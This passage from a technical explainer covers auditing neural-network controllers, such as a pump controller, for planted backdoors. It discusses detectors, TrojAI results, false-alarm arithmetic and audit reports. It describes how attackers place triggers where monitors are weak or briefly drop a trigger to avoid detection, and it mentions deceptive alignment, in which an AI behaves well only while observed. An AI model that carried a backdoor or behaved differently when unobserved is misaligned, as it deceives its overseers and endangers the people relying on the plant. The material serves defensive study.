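Under two cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can change a general circuit's output at a single input and hide the change by scrambling the circuit. Even when shown that input, no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient run-time check can work for every possible network. ARC considers ordinary training unlikely to produce anything so precise.

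Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that this construction needs an attacker who chooses the function directly. An attacker who can only label training examples depends on the training procedure to learn the trigger from those labels. A defender with as many labelled trigger examples could run the same procedure and recover the trigger condition. This is of little help to the pump's operator, because the operator has no such examples and may have bought the network from a vendor who could set its weights directly.

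### Triggers that the attacker chooses

The theorem depends on the random draw in step 2. Suppose controller A runs the pump whenever the tank is at least half full, and controller B does the same except in the small box, where it stops. An attacker who could choose the trigger might start with A and add the stop as a backdoor, or start with B, where the stop protects against ice in the outlet, and remove it. A defender who sees B stop in the box can't tell whether B is the altered controller or the original. When the trigger is drawn at random after the original function is chosen, it is very unlikely to land on a rare legitimate exception.

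Real attackers choose their triggers, and one who knows about the monitor can choose states where the surrogate is unreliable. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, for example, made most of their errors in crowded conditions. A backdoor that acted only in those conditions would produce disagreements where operators had learned to expect them. The theorem is therefore good evidence about triggers unrelated to the surrogate's weak spots, but little evidence about triggers placed there on purpose.

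Christiano and colleagues recognize a similar limit in the application that motivated their work. They use backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. That trigger is not chosen at random, and ARC warns that training a new model could reproduce the same problem.

### False alarms on an ordinary day

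Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagreed with their networks on 2.1% of states. If each disagreement raised an alarm, a plant making one decision a second would get about 1,800 alarms a day, more than anyone would investigate. To get down to one alarm a day, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.999%.

A high score in the game would not solve this. Only half of the games present an ordinary input, so a defender who wins 99% of all games might still reject 2% of ordinary inputs, also about 1,700 false alarms a day.

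For continuous actions, the operator can ignore small differences. If the variable-speed pump's surrogate is off by at most 0.05 because of rounding, an alarm threshold of 0.2 prevents false alarms from rounding and still catches a drop from full speed to zero at the first reading. It does not catch a backdoor that slows the pump by 0.15, which could matter if the inflow requires full speed. For on/off actions, the operator can ignore disagreements close to the tree's thresholds or those where the network is unsure. Neither rule delays the alarm, but both leave the same triggers unchecked as they do in a worst-case check.

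Another option is to wait for several disagreements in a row. How much this helps depends on whether ordinary disagreements are independent. The last column of the table assumes that after one disagreement, the next reading also disagrees 80% of the time.

| Disagreements required in a row | Added delay | False alarms a day, independent | False alarms a day, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,776 | 363 |
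| 3 | 2 seconds | 0.8 | 232 |
| 5 | 4 seconds | 0.0003 | 149 |
| 10 | 9 seconds | practically none | 49 |
| 30 | 29 seconds | practically none | 0.6 |

*Calculated for 2.1% disagreement and one decision a second. Each unbroken run of disagreements counts as one alarm.*

An alarm that requires five disagreements in a row would go off falsely about once in eight years if disagreements were independent, but 149 times a day if they came in runs. Runs are more realistic for a pump, because the tank's level can stay between the network's threshold and the tree's for many readings.

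The delay also helps the attacker. If the tank stays in the trigger box for a minute, a rule that requires 30 disagreements in a row acts only after half that time. An attacker who controls the signal can avoid the rule by removing the trigger for one reading in every 30. Requiring 20 disagreements in the last 30 readings would catch this attack but cause more false alarms.

The acceptable delay depends on the plant. In tests of *PolicyGuard*, a detector that works without a surrogate, backdoored agents usually failed only after at least seven harmful steps in a row in Atari games and ten in simulated robot contests. A rule that waits for five such steps in a row would usually leave at least two steps to recover in the Atari games and five in the robot contests.

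Stopping the harm also requires a safe fallback action. For the pump, this could be "run", at least while the tank holds enough water. A drone might hover, although that is not always safe in a crowd. The tree's own action is a natural choice, but if the operator uses it whenever the models disagree, the network has no influence, because its action is applied only when it matches the tree's. The network is worth keeping only if the operator sometimes lets it overrule the tree, and each such exception is also an opportunity for a backdoor to act.

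### Detectors that use no surrogate

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the probabilities that the network gives to its actions. At each step, it computes

B = ½ Σ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²

where p_k is the current probability of action k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. The detector treats a step as abnormal if B exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in clean runs. After five abnormal steps in a row, it replaces the network's action half of the time with the one that was most common at the same point in clean runs.

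The guard worked well in the Atari tests. In Breakout, a backdoored agent's average score fell from 445 to 33 when the trigger was present and rose to 518 with the guard on. When the trigger was absent, the guard did not lower the score. It also added little computing time, with 1,000 episodes taking 16.2 minutes instead of 13.8.

But B does not depend on the state, so it would not reveal the pump's backdoor. If the network is nearly certain of every action and runs the pump half of the time, each μ and σ is 0.5, and B is about 1 at every reading. B is the same whether the network switches the pump off when the tank is nearly full or nearly empty. The replacement actions have a similar weakness because the guard chooses them by elapsed time. That may suit a game that always starts the same way, but a tank can be at any level an hour into a run. A surrogate uses the current state for both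 detection and replacement.

PolicyGuard evaluates the state and action together. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. It then flags state-action pairs unlike those in the episodes, because the model gives them a high uncertainty. The model needs whole episodes, so PolicyGuard completes the current one with endings from recorded episodes. It doesn't need access to the network's weights or action probabilities.

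| Method | Test | False positives | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | three robot contests | 1% of episodes | 88–92% of triggered episodes |
| PolicyGuard | Pong and Breakout, a recent attack | about 10% of steps | 75–80% of triggered steps |
| Tree beside network | drones without a backdoor | 2.1% of steps | not measured |

BehaviorGuard's 1% false-alarm rate is per episode and PolicyGuard's 10% is per step, so the rates are not directly comparable. If an episode lasted 200 seconds, BehaviorGuard would raise about four false alarms over the 432 episodes in a day, but each episode's score is complete only when the episode ends. At one decision a second, PolicyGuard would raise more than 8,000 false alarms a day, over four times as many as the drone trees.

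PolicyGuard has several steps in which to detect an attack. If its results were independent from step to step, it would flag at least one of the first four triggered steps over 99% of the time, but it would also flag at least one of any four ordinary steps 34% of the time. Requiring three flags out of four would reduce false positives to 0.4% but would also lower detection to about 74%. PolicyGuard only detects attacks, so the paper suggests combining it with a safe default action.

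Both methods need clean runs for calibration and have been tested only in simulation. BehaviorGuard's tests did not include attackers who try to keep the action probabilities normal. PolicyGuard was tested against attackers who chose harmful actions with low uncertainty, and they could not train a working backdoor without lowering the agent's ordinary performance and raising its uncertainty again. This is encouraging, but the experiment used trained backdoors, and a hard-coded switch to low-uncertainty actions would avoid the training problem. PolicyGuard did detect ordinary hard-coded backdoors about as well as trained ones.

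Unlike either detector, a tree lets the operator see which tests led to its action when that action differs from the network's. However, the tree's detection rate has not been measured, so it can't be compared with the detectors' rates.

### Running the tree instead of the network

If the operator would trust the tree whenever it disagrees with the network, it may be simpler to remove the network and let the tree control the plant. The single-test pump tree performs just as well without the network. On harder tasks, performance can drop sharply, as with the VIPER tree for landing a simulated spacecraft. Fidelity does not predict this drop well, so the operator has to test how well the tree controls the plant.

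In return, verification covers the controller that runs the plant. A proof that the tree always runs the pump when the level reading is above half full applies to every reading the controller receives. A fault found in the tree, like the one in Bastani and colleagues' Pong player, is then a real fault to repair. The proof still does not protect against false sensor readings, and any claim about the tank's actual level also depends on the model of the plant.

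The replacement is free of the backdoor only if the distillation data contained no trigger states, or if the tree grouped any it did contain with ordinary states. Hong and colleagues distilled image classifiers on clean photographs, which contained no triggers, and the backdoors did not transfer. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether either condition holds.

Sampling methods that help an audit find a backdoor also make the surrogate more likely to copy it. A large uniform sample includes states from the pump's trigger box, so a lightly pruned tree trained on it will reproduce the backdoor. An engineer would see and delete the extra leaf in a six-leaf tree, but could miss it in a tree with 1,800 leaves and put that tree into service. A tree meant for control should therefore be trained on separate data from ordinary operation, and the operator should compare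 it with any tree from the audit before installing it.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) consider the general problem of learning a clean replacement for a suspect function by querying it. They argue that this is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than learning from scratch, which cannot always be achieved without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. An operator with an untampered simulator could therefore consider training a new controller in it, perhaps directly as a tree. That may take longer than distillation, but none of the training labels would come from the suspect network.

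## How can an auditor tell a backdoor from an ordinary disagreement?

Tests for backdoors also flag clean controllers, so the probability that a flagged controller has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 1% of supplied controllers have one, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 controllers, 100 have a backdoor and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged controller has a backdoor is therefore 90/1,080, or about 8%.

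The 1% is only an assumption. If the true share were one in 1,000, the probability of a backdoor after a flag would be below 1%. Passing the test lowers the probability from the assumed 1% to about 0.1%.

### Adding a second test

The effect of further tests is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a controller is backdoored start at 1 to 99, and each flag from a test like this one multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After two flags the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%, and after three the probability is 88%. However, an auditor who acts only when all three tests flag a controller will miss 27% of the backdoored ones.

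This calculation requires the tests to be independent, meaning that clean controllers that fail one test are no more likely than other clean controllers to fail the next. Two searches for disagreement with the same tree are not independent, because one misplaced threshold can make a clean controller fail both. If 40% of the clean controllers that fail the first test also fail the second, the second flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only 2.25, and the probability after two flags is 17% instead of 45%.

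The best evidence on shared errors comes from TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Teams submitted backdoor detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on networks the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that in most of the first 12 rounds, which mainly used image and text models, at least half of the teams misclassified the same 4% to 14% of clean networks. If six detectors each had a 10% false-alarm rate and erred independently, three or more would flag the same clean network only 1.6% of the time.

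The clean networks that fooled many teams had often gone through more adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs to make a network more robust. In one round, half of them were trained on the same one of the 11 data sets in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues do not claim that either caused the errors.

An auditor should combine tests that use different kinds of evidence. For example, some TrojAI detectors look for unusual statistics in a network's weights instead of examining its actions. One such method did well on two sets of control policies, but it needs a collection of similar networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

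### TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Three of the environments that Ashcraft and colleagues built were the basis for TrojAI rounds on control policies.

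| Environment | Policies | Detectors | Mean AUC | False alarms at 90% detection | Chance that a flagged policy has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 2.5% | 27% |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 16% | 5% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 15% | 6% |

*The first four columns are from Reese and colleagues. The last two are calculated on the assumptions that 1% of policies have a backdoor and that the scores of clean and backdoored policies follow bell curves of equal width.*

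Even with an AUC of 0.95, a detector can raise about 16 false alarms for every backdoor it finds when the base rate is 1%. The averages also somewhat overstate performance, because they include only detectors that had met a minimum standard.

The best detector in the Safety Gymnasium round had an AUC of 0.999. But if half of the 80 policies were clean, even no false alarms on those 40 would only show that the false-alarm rate was below about 7%. At that rate, a flagged policy could have only an 11% chance of containing a backdoor.

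Controllers that worked well were harder to classify. In Colorful Memory, detectors were right about 95% of the time for policies with lower rewards in normal operation, and 85% for those with higher rewards. Safety Gymnasium had a similar gap between less and more successful policies. This matters because a vendor will normally supply a controller that works well. For one wall pattern in Colorful Memory, only five of the 17 detectors correctly classified the policy that had it.

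Reese and colleagues also warn that detectors easily overfit to the networks used to develop them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on grid worlds applies to pumps.

### Following up one flagged region

Given these base rates, an auditor should treat a flag as a reason to test further. Suppose 7,500 uniform queries to the pump's network produce three disagreements with the tree near x = 0.91 and y = 0.11. The auditor can start with the test that takes the least effort and stop if an innocent explanation fits.

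| Follow-up test | Cost for the pump | Innocent explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the query with small changes | 20 queries | a near-tie or an isolated adversarial example |
| Map the region | 40 queries | a misplaced or slanted ordinary boundary |
| Sample inside the region | 300 queries | scattered errors and harmless choices |
| Replay in closed loop | a few simulated runs | a mistake that the controller soon corrects |
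| Check whether the readings can reach the network | an engineer's time | arbitrary actions in impossible states |
| Compare with independently trained policies | 20 or more training runs | a weakness common to networks trained for this task |

The auditor first repeats the exact query, because some policies are partly random. The auditor then shifts both readings by up to 0.005 in 20 random ways, and the network outputs "off" each time. If the alarm had instead been at x = 0.502, because the tree's threshold was at 0.505, about half of the shifts would have removed the disagreement.

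Bisection places the region's edges at x = 0.90 and 0.92 and at y = 0.10 and 0.12. The region is 0.4 away from the ordinary threshold, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain it. The network correctly runs the pump at x = 0.95 and y = 0.11, where training data were probably as scarce as in the region. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the network acts arbitrarily in the region because it was trained on few full, cold tanks.

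The auditor draws 300 random states inside the region, and the network switches the pump off in all of them. By the rule of three, it takes the other action in less than 1% of the region, with 95% confidence. Switching the pump off is also the harmful action when the tank is this full, so the disagreement isn't a tie between two equally good choices.

TrojAI provides some evidence that consistency helps distinguish backdoors from ordinary disagreements. Its researchers optimized small patches to cause errors in clean and backdoored networks that classify traffic signs. Excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, none of the small patches placed on the sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

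Inconsistency is weaker evidence against a backdoor, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may only need a trigger that works occasionally. Reese and colleagues also tested detectors on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. Four detectors that had been perfect on reliable triggers did worse on these, and the worst result was close to guessing.

The auditor runs a closed-loop simulation from x = 0.91 and y = 0.11, with an inflow that the pump can normally handle. The pump stops, and the level rises to 0.92, where the state leaves the box. The pump then restarts and lowers the level back into the box. The tank stays about 92% full while the water remains cold, so a surge that a half-full tank would absorb makes it overflow. If the tree controls the pump instead, the level falls to 0.5. The single queries did not show that the wrong action has lasting consequences.

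For some networks, an auditor cannot even reproduce the alarm with single queries. The Colorful Memory policies have internal memory, and the trigger pattern can appear in their input well before they reach the turning where they choose the wrong object. In such cases the auditor has to replay the whole run.

The plant's engineers confirm that inflow alone can bring the tank to these readings. Someone with access to the wiring could do more damage by continuously sending the network x = 0.91 and y = 0.11. The pump would then stay off no matter how high the real level rose, and the tank would overflow.

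Software can sometimes do this check. In one of TrojAI's malware rounds, a tool tested whether an altered list of file properties could still belong to a valid PDF. For a plant, the auditor also needs to know who can access the signals between the sensors and the network.

### Comparison with independently trained policies

The last test, which takes the most resources, is to train new policies for the same task, with the same type of network, in a simulator that the vendor neither supplied nor altered. If most of them also switch the pump off in the box, the cause is probably the task, the reward or the training method. If none do, the supplied network is unusual.

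The result can be very clear. In Ashcraft and colleagues' robot experiment, clean policies rarely went to the red circle even when the trigger was present. But training is partly random, and in many runs of their wider experiments the policy never learned the task. An auditor should exclude those policies, because a badly trained policy makes so many mistakes that a backdoor could look normal by comparison.

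Suppose the auditor trains 20 good policies and all of them run the pump throughout the box. With 95% confidence, fewer than 14% of policies trained this way would switch it off there. But this comparison is biased against the supplied network, because the auditor chose the box after seeing that network fail in it. Each of the 20 policies might have a narrow failure somewhere else.

It is fairer to run the whole audit, including the initial search, on the trusted policies and count how many have a region that passes the same follow-up tests. This measures the false-alarm rate of the complete procedure. If none of 20 trusted policies has such a region, the false-alarm rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. If 1% of controllers have backdoors and the audit detects 90% of them, the probability that a flagged controller has a backdoor could then be as low as 6%. With no false alarms in 300 trusted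 policies, this lower bound rises to 48%. Training 300 policies may be practical for a small pump network but not for a large robot policy.

An auditor who has only the suspect network can compare it with students distilled from it, which takes less compute than training new policies from scratch. According to Reese and colleagues, one of the most successful TrojAI methods for this situation distilled several students and tested statistically how far they differed from the original network. The method treats these differences as evidence of a backdoor, since a backdoored network tends to differ from its students. But because the students learn from the suspect network, they are less independent than policies trained from scratch, and some may copy the backdoor.

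### Why these tests do not prove intent

Every test confirms that the pump's box is a real, harmful and unusual region, but the tests can't show that somebody planted it, because ordinary training can leave similar weaknesses. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found small image patches that worked like triggers in networks trained on clean data, and similar weaknesses in a text model. The paper compares them to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which programmers rarely introduce on purpose.

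Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. They regard planted triggers as effectively a different class of attack because the patches they found in clean networks were less reliable. That conclusion is based on one round of traffic-sign classifiers, so it is weak evidence about pumps.

In another experiment, a network classified satellite images by the type of facility they showed. Its error rate on military facilities differed sharply for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. Nobody had planted this weakness, but an opponent who discovered it might be able to exploit it.

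TrojAI researchers designed simple environments that rewarded an agent for behaving well under observation and differently afterward, to see whether it would learn this switch by itself. No agent did, although the researchers could easily train the behavior in deliberately. This is limited evidence that control policies don't readily develop such a switch on their own in small environments, and it doesn't show how often they develop other narrow failures.

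A trigger can also resemble a legitimate emergency rule. A vendor might say that the pump stops in the box to avoid damage from ice in the outlet. The region's shape counts against this explanation, because a rule about ice should also apply to colder water, and the network runs the pump at y = 0.05. An attacker could remove this evidence by extending the region to all temperatures below 0.12, but that would multiply its area by six and make it easier to find.

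The auditor should therefore ask for the written requirement behind any such rule. A document that predates training is much better evidence than an explanation offered after the rule was flagged. Evidence of intent has to come from records like this, training records, and logs of who could change the network or the simulator. Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance as well as testing it, but they list telling malicious backdoors from natural weaknesses as a problem for future research.

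### What an audit report should record

Reporting that an audit "found no backdoor" is of little use unless the report also states the limits of the search. The main entries for the pump could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | uniform, both sensors from 0 to 1 |
| Number of queries | 7,500 in the search and 360 in follow-up |
| Smallest trigger mass the search could have found | 0.0004 under uniform sampling, with 95% probability |
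| Certification set | all readings from 0 to 1, except within 0.01 of the tree's threshold |
| Unresolved alarms | pump off for x from 0.90 to 0.92 and y from 0.10 to 0.12 |

The rule of three gives the smallest detectable trigger mass only if the auditor would recognize a single trigger state among the ordinary disagreements. If the auditor would notice only a cluster of at least three, the figure for 7,500 queries rises to 0.00084, about twice the mass of the pump's box. The report should state which assumption it uses.

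The audit should also convert the probability mass into a share of each sensor's range. A mass of 0.0004 corresponds to 2% of each sensor's range with two sensors but 27% with six, so the same 7,500 queries would be a much weaker test of a six-sensor controller. The figure also does not cover injected readings outside the sampled ranges.

The entry for the certification set should list everything the worst-case check left out, including tolerance bands and any boxes the verifier could not decide. If the auditor ran no worst-case check, the auditor should enter "none". The auditor should also report how often the same procedure flagged trusted controllers, because readers need that rate to interpret an alarm.

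For each unresolved alarm, the auditor should report the region, the network's action there, the follow-up test results and the tests that nobody ran. For the pump, the auditor would report that the region is real and harmful in simulation, 20 trusted policies do not share it, the vendor has produced no written requirement for it, and its origin is unknown.
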